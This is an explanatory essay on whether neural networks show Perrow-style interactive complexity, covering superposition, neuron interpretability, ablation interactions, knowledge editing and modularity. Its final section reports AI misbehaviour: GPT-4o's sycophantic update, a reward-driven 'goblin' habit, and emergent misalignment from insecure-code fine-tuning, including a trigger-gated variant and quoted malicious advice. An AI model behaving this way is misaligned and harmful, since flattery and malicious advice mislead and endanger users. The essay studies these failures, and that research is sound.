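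But the training loss accounts for interference only on the training data. If two features never occurred together during training, their overlap did not raise the loss, however large it was, so nothing pushed gradient descent to reduce it. A user who later brings them together triggers an interaction that no one has assessed. The loss also averages errors without regard to their consequences, so a wrong drug dose may count no more than a wrong cricket score. Interference on new inputs can be much closer to the hidden connections Perrow described than the interference accepted on familiar ones.

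### The case for superposition in real models

A toy network with five invented features does not show that large models also store features in overlapping directions. The main evidence that they do has been that many of their neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. If features overlap in this way, each neuron helps represent many of them and should respond to a mixture.

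Sparse autoencoders, such as the one that Bricken and colleagues trained, provided further support. Their training objective shows what the method assumes. In simplified form, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction and each f is the strength of a feature. The first part keeps the reconstruction accurate. The second part penalises the total strength of the active features, so that the autoencoder uses few at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. If the layer holds many rare features in overlapping directions, this procedure has a good chance of recovering them. The features it finds are often much easier to describe than the neurons.

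This success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty favours sparse features whether or not the original network uses them. Sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, also produce features that score well on common measures of interpretability. Some of the structure in these features may come from the text rather than the network.

### The case for clean neurons

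In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its best-known evidence, including some that Cammarata had helped to produce. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car feature in an image-recognition network, InceptionV1, that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and this became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, so the network was not storing the car there. The neuron for cats and cars also has a simpler explanation, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an *MIT Technology Review* article on the essay: it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

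Cammarata's most direct challenge to the toy model is an experiment on InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in architecture, at the same size and on the same data, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Results were similar across a 300-fold range of network sizes. Under the toy model, a smaller network should pack unrelated features together, but the neurons in Cammarata's smaller networks represented broader concepts. One neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind.

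The evidence on language models is more preliminary. Cammarata audited the open model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90 percent of the poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks many neurons that look mixed started with one meaning and expanded from it. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

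These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines, and a strict judge might call those separate jobs. Even if the 90 percent figure is right, the network could still be interactively complex, because Perrow expected the great majority of interactions in any system to be orderly. A model of this size still has tens of thousands of unexplained poles.

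Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically on another Qwen model, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in these groups raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The descriptions were less successful as substitutes for the neurons. When the researchers ablated a neuron and put in activations simulated from its description, this undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage, and only where the activations were strong. They accept that some neurons have unrelated roles, such as one that mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare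 second role concerning tornadoes.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion by examining what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active both for a question about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for a question about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron contributes the name "John" to both answers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer.

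This result makes mixed neurons much easier to understand, but the common-mode connection remains. The "John" neuron has a single, understandable output, and two unrelated facts depend on it. Altering the neuron to change one answer would also alter something the other answer depends on. However, Shone and Dunlap find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so such a fault would often have a limited effect.

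### Replies to the new findings

*Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata's essay drew enthusiasm online, where one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, but also doubts from three other researchers. Potts, of Stanford University, called the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata grants that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. This is a large concession on Perrow's question, because interactions by definition involve combinations.

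In a more detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. If 1 percent of those 286,000 neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once, nearly 3,000 neurons would do so on every token. This only illustrates the scale, because Shone and Dunlap's rate comes from sampled cases in other conditions. inneratom-ai has announced a test of the 90 percent estimate itself but has not yet published it.

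The findings may also depend on which inputs the researchers tried. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one reason for studying the inside of models was their unexpected behaviour outside their training data. A neuron may serve one function across billions of tokens of ordinary text and still respond to something odd in an unusual prompt. Training has also not penalised interference on such inputs.

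### Overlap between the layers

Clean neurons and superposition can exist in the same model, because a transformer also stores information outside its neurons. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which later layers read. In GPT-3, the residual stream has 12,288 numbers, and about 4.7 million neurons write to it. Even if every neuron had only one function, their millions of output directions could not all be at right angles in 12,288 dimensions.

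*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues for this division. Linsefors expects overlapping features in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the MLP neurons, which are the ordinary neurons between the attention layers. Superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The argument relies partly on toy models, but it would explain both sets of findings. It also fits the finding in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders.

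If Linsefors is right, the hidden connections lie between the parts and not within them. Researchers can calculate a "virtual weight" between any two parts by comparing the direction in which one writes to the stream with the direction from which the other reads. In the pentagon, the virtual weight between features 1 and 2 is 0.31, although neither is useful for computing the other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central obstacle to describing a whole model instead of explaining one output at a time.

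In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for these connections in a trained one-layer transformer. They define an interference weight as one that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They scored each weight by how much it affects the output and, where possible, by whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-sized Anthropic model, had found many virtual weights that went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connected were never active together.

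An unused connection of this kind closely resembles the wires behind the coffee maker. It has no function and no effect in ordinary operation, but it would carry a disturbance if an unusual input activated both ends. A list of virtual weights would include it, but among so many other large weights that researchers could not easily tell which ones matter. Many of these connections may be harmless because no realistic input ever activates both ends.

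### Does interference cause actual errors?

A harmful interference weight causes small errors, since the model's loss would be lower without it. Turner and colleagues found evidence of this in a tiny model, where such weights make next-token predictions slightly worse but don't cause conspicuous mistakes.

Interference has larger effects when a model is short of room. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that a small model can fail to learn part of its training data even if the supply of data is infinite, and they tested this on an artificial mixture of tasks. They also trained language models with up to 4 billion weights on text that included unusual tasks at various frequencies. The largest models learned even the rarest tasks, but interference from other tasks kept the smallest from learning them. Sharing harmed these small models by preventing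 them from acquiring a skill, whereas the network in the pentagon example has learned all five features and goes wrong only when two of them occur together.

An older experiment is closer to that case. *Talking Heads (2024)* reports that a language model has trouble copying the right item from a list in its prompt when many items crowd a limited space inside the model. The researchers used the mechanism they had found to edit the model's weights and internal representations, which often raised its accuracy by more than 20 percent. Because changing the crowded space improved the answers, the crowding was probably a cause of the errors. The task was artificial, though, and it is fairly predictable that a model will make more mistakes with a longer list.

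Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found pairs in which each vector steered a model towards a different task, such as writing with a negative tone, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. This looks like features 1 and 3 combining to produce feature 2. The mechanism may be different, though, because later layers process the sum nonlinearly, so simple overlap need not be involved. Hewitt rejects the objection that such vectors are unnatural and asks critics to define a natural one. But he used gradient descent to search for the vectors, so under any definition they don't show how often ordinary text produces the same kind of combination.

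## Can the behaviour of a network be predicted from its parts taken one at a time?

Hewitt's steering vectors are an extreme example of a pair that does something neither member does alone. If such combinations were common inside trained networks, researchers could learn little about a network's behaviour by testing its parts separately. They can check how common these combinations are by removing parts one at a time and together, then comparing how much the network's performance drops.

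### Measuring an interaction

Let E(A) be the loss in some score when researchers ablate part A. The interaction between two parts is the joint loss minus the two separate losses:

I(A, B) = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

Suppose that removing A lowers the model's score by 1 point, removing B lowers it by 1 point, and removing both lowers it by 8. The interaction is 8 − 1 − 1 = 6, and someone who had tested each part separately would have expected a drop of only 2. Backup parts produce this pattern. If A and B can supply the same information, each can make up for most of the loss of the other, so only removing both shows how much the model depended on them.

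An interaction can also be negative. If B only processes A's output, removing either part might lower the score by 8 points. Removing both also lowers it by 8, because removing one already breaks the path, so the interaction is 8 − 16 = −8.

The measured interaction depends on the scale of the score. A language model gives each possible token a number called a logit and then converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose only two answers are possible and the right one leads by 4 logits, which gives it a probability of 98 percent. Removing either A or B reduces the lead by 2 logits, and removing both reduces it by 4, so the interaction is zero. But in probabilities, removing either one lowers the right answer to 88 percent, and removing both lowers it to 50 percent. The separate losses are about 10 points each and the joint loss is 48, so the interaction is 28 points.

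The number of combinations also grows quickly. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has only 144 attention heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Most studies therefore test combinations that researchers already have reason to suspect.

### Backups and self-repair

GPT-2 small contains a well-documented set of backup attention heads. In the standard test, a prompt mentions Mary and John and ends with John giving a drink to somebody, and the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, or from odds of about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Eight backup heads had compensated. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum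 of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup, a part that has no effect until another part is gone, can look the same as a useless part on every single-part measurement of the intact model. Their method therefore removes the three main heads first and measures how much more each remaining head then matters. It ranked a known backup above an ordinary head about 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that left the model intact. Removing other sets of three heads that caused similar damage did not reveal the backups. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports that, of ten heads tested on the same task, three had almost no effect when tested singly but had clear effects in pairs.

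Whole layers can compensate for one another too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing one attention layer's output with the output it gave on other prompts. When that layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 percent of the loss in the answer's logit. Most other attention layers hardly reacted, and the researchers called the layers "relatively loosely coupled". The compensation puzzled them because a model in normal use never loses a layer, and the developers of this one had not used dropout, which switches off random parts during training and so encourages the network to develop backups.

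Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation that removes much of the mystery. They argue that the compensating parts do not switch on in an emergency. These parts are counterweights, which push against the answer all the time in proportion to the signal from an earlier part, and they push less when that signal weakens. To test this, the researchers varied the signal by degrees instead of deleting it. They found that a later part's contribution to the right answer follows a straight line:

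contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the earlier signal, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. The constants own and γ belong to the later part, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, the later part contributes −2, so removing it would raise the score by 2 points. Without the earlier signal, it contributes 1, so removing it would lower the score by 1 point. The interaction between the two parts is the difference, 1 − (−2) = 3, which equals −γ.

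Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 such parts in four models that judged whether statements were true, and 68 responded reliably to the signal, 52 of them as counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two intermediate strengths with a typical error of 9 percent of the part's range. The alignment between the earlier part's output weights and the later part's input weights also predicted the size of γ fairly well before any experiment (rank correlation 0.73). The main evidence comes from one task and one position in the text, but they also tested the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law. All seven were counterweights, which does not fit well with the idea that backups are idle until needed.

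Self-repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six models of the Pythia family, all trained on the same data, on the name task. In each model, they removed enough heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The smallest model, with 410 million weights, recovered the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, was still about 0.38 logits short. The smallest model also had heads that lowered the right name's score much more strongly in normal operation, so it had more opposition that could ease when the supporting heads were removed, as the counterweight explanation predicts.

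This matters to engineers who compress models by storing weights less precisely. Gupta and colleagues compressed ten heads in the smallest Pythia model. This cut the heads' direct support by 1.70 logits but reduced the right name's lead by only 0.54. An engineer who tested compression only on a small model might wrongly expect it to do as little harm in a large one. In Perrow's terms, self-repair is a kind of slack, and the larger models in this family have less of it. But they are also easier to study one part at a time, because compensation hides less of the effect of removing each part.

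### Nonlinear does not mean complex

An interaction can be nonlinear in the mathematical sense but linear in Perrow's. A safe that needs two keys is mathematically nonlinear because neither key opens it alone, but its users understand how the keys work together. Similarly, when a network treats "not good" differently from "not" and "good" taken separately, its makers wanted that interaction.

We therefore cannot tell from the size of I(A, B) whether an interaction is complex. The counterweights produce a substantial interaction that nobody planned, but anyone who has measured γ can predict it. A small interaction can change an answer for no reason that anyone can find. The measure shows whether parts combine, which is only the first of the three tests.

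### Single weights that ruin a model

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) reported that removing a single weight could ruin a model with billions of them. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the test on more models. Setting the known super weights to zero in OLMo-7B, an open model, raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent, because picking the most likely of four fixed answers is easier than writing text.

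All five models with super weights at published positions collapsed in this way. In five others, the researchers removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. These five may have super weights elsewhere, but the result shows that size alone is not enough to identify a super weight. Super weights cause unusually large activations, and in the smaller OLMo-1B, nine positions produced them on all 1,000 text samples.

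A super weight is a common-mode connection, since many functions depend on it. But researchers confirm that it matters by testing one part at a time, so it is not evidence of an interaction. In Perrow's scheme, its removal would be a component failure, like a break at a dam's weakest point.

Retraining gives better evidence that these weights depend on others. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on a multiple-choice task and kept the rest fixed. Accuracy fell from 61 percent to 26 percent, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights, in the layers that contain most of the largest weights, raised accuracy from 61 to 64 percent. Apparently the large weights work only in combination with the weights around them, and changing the large ones alone disrupts that combination.

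### Side effects of changing a fact

Companies rarely switch off parts of a released model, but they do update the factual information it contains. If an update changed one fact and made the model's answers about others less accurate, that would be an unplanned interaction with practical consequences.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, mapped 432,562 facts from Wikipedia as a grach in which facts are neighbours if they share a person, place or thing. They fine-tuned four models, with 2 to 31 billion weights, on false replacements for facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They then retested each model on facts up to five links from the replaced ones that it had previously answered correctly. The retested answer became wrong in roughly 36 percent of about 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and a retested one.

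Confusion between similar names, such as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps, explains few of the errors. Very similar names raised the error rate to 64 percent but made up less than 1 percent of the pairs. Popularity predicted errors better, in that facts whose answers appear in many other facts were more likely to go wrong. Changing such a fact also generally caused more errors elsewhere. The overall error rate is so high that some of it may come from general damage by the fine-tuning, not from links between particular facts. Zhang and colleagues mixed unrelated questions into the training to limit this damage, and used 50 unrelated questions to check for it.

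Other work suggests that side effects are more predictable than they look. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, describe an edit to a political fact that changes a model's answer about music. Before any edit, they recorded the activations for each fact at one layer and measured the overlap between facts by the cosine of the angle between their activations, as in the pentagon example. Across five editing methods and three models, the rank correlation between this overlap and the side effects ranged from about 0.70 to 0.92. They chose pairs to cover a wide range of side effects, which tends to raise a correlation, so it may be lower for typical pairs. Still, measuring the facts one at a time and then comparing them can show a good deal about which ones will disturb each other.

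Distance in meaning also helps predict which other knowledge a change will damage. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for making a model forget dangerous biology. All eight also reduced accuracy on other topics, most of all on those close in meaning to the target. Removing knowledge of viruses, for example, might harm answers about allergies. The pattern was nearly identical across four models, so the researchers attribute it to the forgetting method rather than the model. The errors that Zhang and colleagues found five links away do not necessarily contradict this, because facts several links apart can still be close in meaning.

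Repeated editing is the clearest case of changes that look harmless but add up to serious damage. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports on five pairings of a model and an editing method after 1,000 edits in a row. In three of them, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to between 21 and 28 percent, where guessing would give 25. The usual checks did not reveal the problem, because every edit still counted as successful and nearby facts looked normal. Similarly, the indicator light at Three Mile Island confirmed that the plant had sent the signal but did not show the valve's position. The damage to the models was hidden only from people who relied on the usual checks, since the exam revealed it immediately.

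The collapse does not happen with every method or model. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) found that an editing method called ROME destroyed its earlier edits and unrelated facts within 25 edits. MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers, passed the same test. In the 1,000-edit experiment, however, MEMIT ruined one model while another still scored 60.5 percent on the exam, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference. That experiment gave MEMIT less data than its designers recommend, which may have contributed to the collapse.

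A single edit can ruin a model, but in this case researchers know the conditions that lead to the failure. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a ROME edit that placed China in Antarctica and raised the model's perplexity 50-fold. Earlier work had found that ROME can fail when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, as "China" was. An edit that made Paris the capital of Germany, with the subject later in the prompt, did not cause this damage. The calculation for the China edit also produced values about a thousand times outside their normal range, so software could have flagged it before anyone used the edited model.

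### Small circuits and sparse interactions

Other experiments suggest that most of a network can be ignored when explaining a particular ability. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb to match its subject, as in "the parents are". The model has about 459,000 neurons in its ordinary layers. The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated effect, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all the others to their average activations. They then measured what they call faithfulness:

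faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(none))

The score m is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, and "none" means that every neuron is set to its average. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 for "none" and 4.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 95 percent. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to 100 percent, and removing only those neurons left the model with almost no ability to choose the right verb. The test used simple sentences built from four templates, and the same neuron at two positions in the text counts as two neurons.

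This result limits where the interactions can be, but does not rule them out. Two hundred neurons still form 19,900 pairs. When Arora and colleagues traced this ability through the connections among 1,000 leading neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 percent faithfulness.

Some circuits resemble Perrow's linear sequences. When the model is prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates neurons for Texas and then neurons for Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model output the capital of a different state. The steps depend completely on one another, so the interaction is strong, but they occur in an order that a person can follow.

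Interactions between the words of a prompt also seem to be sparse. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that hides different combinations of words, records how the model's output changes, and looks for the few combinations that matter. It handles inputs of about 1,000 words or other pieces. Its account of the output was up to 20 percent more accurate than accounts that score each word separately, so the interactions matter even though they are few. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that when a large group of words matters together, smaller groups within it usually do too. A search can therefore start with small groups, and this one needed only a tenth as many runs of the model as *SPEX*. A dormant backup would be harder to find this way, because it has no visible effect until its partner is gone. Both methods study the input, however, and interactions between words could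 be sparse even if interactions between internal parts are not.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examines internal parts, in a network trained on biological data. Researchers removed eight sets of three features and recorded 5,000 effects on other features. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1 percent of cases and larger in only seven cases (0.14 percent). Adding up the separate effects would usually have overestimated the damage in this network. However, eight sets are a very small sample, and the researchers had not selected the features as likely backups for one another.

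### Modules and near-decomposability

Herbert Simon, an American economist and computer scientist, called a mostly separable system "nearly decomposable" in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) gives his two conditions: each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only "in an aggregate way" in the long run.

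Simon's example was a building in which heat spreads quickly within each room but slowly through the walls. Studying one room is enough to predict its temperature over the next few minutes. Over a day, the neighbouring rooms matter too, but only through their average temperatures. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) describes the grouping in terms of orders of magnitude, so interactions within a group should be at least about ten times as strong as those between groups.

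Large language models come close to that ratio in one study. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave six models with 24 to 123 billion weights 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, reasoning about people and reasoning about physical objects. For each task, the researchers found the most important 0.1 percent of neurons and replaced their activations with those from a slightly different problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on other tasks of the same kind but only 2.5 percent on tasks of other kinds, although nobody had designed the models to separate them. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but did not separate the kinds of reasoning from each other.

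*Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), a smaller study of three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, found separate groups of neurons for languages and computer code but not for academic subjects. Removing the 2 percent of neurons most specific to Chinese, Spanish, English or code badly damaged performance in that domain and left the others almost unaffected. None of 939,008 neurons had more than 60 percent of its activity in a single academic subject, although a simple classifier could usually identify the subject from the activations. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that training separates domains that use different tokens, whereas biology and physics questions share most of theirs.

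In the same experiment, removing the code neurons reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did, even though the problems were in English. The labels would not suggest this connection. An engineer who deleted those neurons from a model that never needed to write programs would have damaged its arithmetic. The interaction would have been unfamiliar to the first person who found it, but it is now fairly well established, because it appeared in all three models and Han and colleagues also found that code and mathematics share neurons.

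Whether a network looks modular also depends on the choice of parts. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small networks on several cognitive tasks and tried to damage performance on one task without harming another. In one type of network, removing neurons gave a separation score of 0.00, meaning no separation, while removing directions in the space of activations raised the score to 0.47. The functions were partly separable, but each was spread across the same neurons, so testing only neurons would have made the network look more entangled than it was.

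Researchers can also find groups of parts from a network's weights before running any experiment. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) calculated how strongly each part's output lines up with each later part's input. GPT-2 small has about 630 million such pairs, and the map takes 15 seconds to build. The attention heads formed groups, and removing one group reduced the model's ability to copy a pattern from earlier in its text by 94.7 percent. The map shows which parts could communicate, but not which ones do on a particular input.

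These studies support Simon's first condition better than his second. A tenfold difference in average damage shows that groups of neurons are largely independent, but not that the remaining influence between them is a simple aggregate, like the average temperature next door. If a module for physical reasoning sometimes depended on one precise detail from the language neurons, that dependence would barely affect the average.

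### Few interactions can be enough

Evidence of modularity does not rule out interactive complexity, because Perrow expected complex interactions to be few in any system. A nuclear plant would also look nearly decomposable if engineers switched off one section at a time and averaged the effects on the others.

Testing parts separately gives a good first approximation for many abilities, and researchers are finding more regular patterns in the known exceptions. Backups follow a measurable law in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues studied, and overlap predicts many side effects of editing. The models that collapsed after 1,000 edits fit Perrow's description better. Many edits that each succeeded on their own together caused damage that the standard checks missed and that nobody can yet predict for a given model and method.

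All these results also come from altered networks. An ablation puts a model into a state it would never reach in normal use, and an edit changes its weights. The results show which parts can affect one another, but not how often the parts of an intact network interact badly on an ordinary prompt.

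## Does unexpected behaviour in trained models come from unplanned interactions?

Models can also surprise their makers when nobody has removed parts or edited facts. In 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, a model trained to write insecure code began giving malicious advice on other subjects, and a model trained on lists of numbers developed a preference for owls.

Unexpected behaviour in a trained model is evidence of interactive complexity in Perrow's sense only if several causes combined to produce it, and the combination was unplanned or unfamiliar and was hidden or not understood in time. Surprise alone is not enough, because a model can also behave badly for a simple reason, such as a badly chosen reward.

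### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time. The company promised changes to how the model saved memories, better science and mathematics skills, and more productive conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The new version was also sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

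OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. Developers test many small adjustments to the training process separately, combine them into one model and evaluate that model. In the last stage of training, several reward signals score the model's answers. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

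In its early assessment, OpenAI said these changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the sycophancy when combined. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two training signals that cause no problem separately could favour flattery when combined. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 points above the honest one. If developers add only one new signal, the honest answer still wins by 0.4 points. If they add both, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, and training starts to favour flattery. Even though the scores simply add up, testing each new signal alone would not have revealed the problem.

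The combined model also passed OpenAI's checks. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, and called the decision to trust the test results over the testers' concerns the biggest mistake.

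By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It published the fuller explanation on May 2.

Several changes probably combined to cause the sycophancy, but OpenAI has not shown this. To do so, the company would have to train versions of the model with one change left out at a time, and its account reports no such experiment. Its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". On that reading, the event is closer to a component failure, where the component is one badly chosen reward. Both explanations could be partly right, since the thumbs-up reward may have been the largest of several causes.

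The combination was unplanned, but sycophancy was a known risk. OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, the company's published guidelines discouraged it, and it is easy to foresee that people will sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them.

The lack of a sycophancy test explains why OpenAI missed the behaviour before launch, but not why the model behaved that way. Perrow listed indirect information as a feature of complex systems, so a missing test is compatible with a complex interaction. But the flattery was obvious once people used the model, and OpenAI had identified a plausible cause within a week, so this case is a fairly weak example of interactive complexity.

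### The goblins

A less serious case lasted much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI noticed the increase in November 2025 but was not alarmed. After the launch of GPT-5.4, it noticed a larger increase and traced two thirds of the uses of "goblin" to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5 percent of all answers. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage playful language had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than similar answers without those words.

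A badly chosen reward explains this much, but goblins also became more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread during training. Developers had also reused model-written answers as training examples, and many of these mentioned goblins, so a later model learned the habit from earlier ones. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause.

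The goblin case fits Perrow's definition better than the flattery case does, although it harmed nobody. A reward for one personality and the reuse of old answers combined in a way OpenAI had not planned, and the company took months to find the cause.

### Emergent misalignment

The most studied case began in early 2025 with Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, who had been investigating whether models can describe their own habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure.

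The researchers then asked the model to rate its own alignment, meaning how well it matched human values, and it gave a score of 40 out of 100. This led them to ask it about other subjects. Its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion to feed an unwanted husband muffins laced with antifreeze. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned in this way. On a larger set the rate was 5.9 percent, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

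They also trained models on altered versions of the data. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports most of these comparisons:

| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 ordinary requests, insecure code | Broad misalignment |
| The same requests, secure code | No misalignment |
| Requests for insecure code for teaching purposes, same insecure code | No misalignment |
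| 500 ordinary requests, insecure code | Little misalignment |
| Insecure code only when the request contains a trigger | Misalignment only when the trigger is present |

The comparison with teaching requests is the most useful because the code was identical, which shows that insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. Ordinary requests did not cause it either when secure code followed them. The misalignment came from combining ordinary requests with insecure code. Betley and colleagues took this to mean that the intention implied by the data matters, since someone who gives a stranger flawed code without warning is probably careless or malicious.

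A survey conducted before publication also provides unusually good evidence that experts did not foresee the result. The researchers described various possible findings to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be, and the respondents rated the actual findings as highly surprising. The survey recorded their expectations before they knew the outcome, whereas Perrow could only argue after the accident that the staff at Three Mile Island had no reason to expect it.

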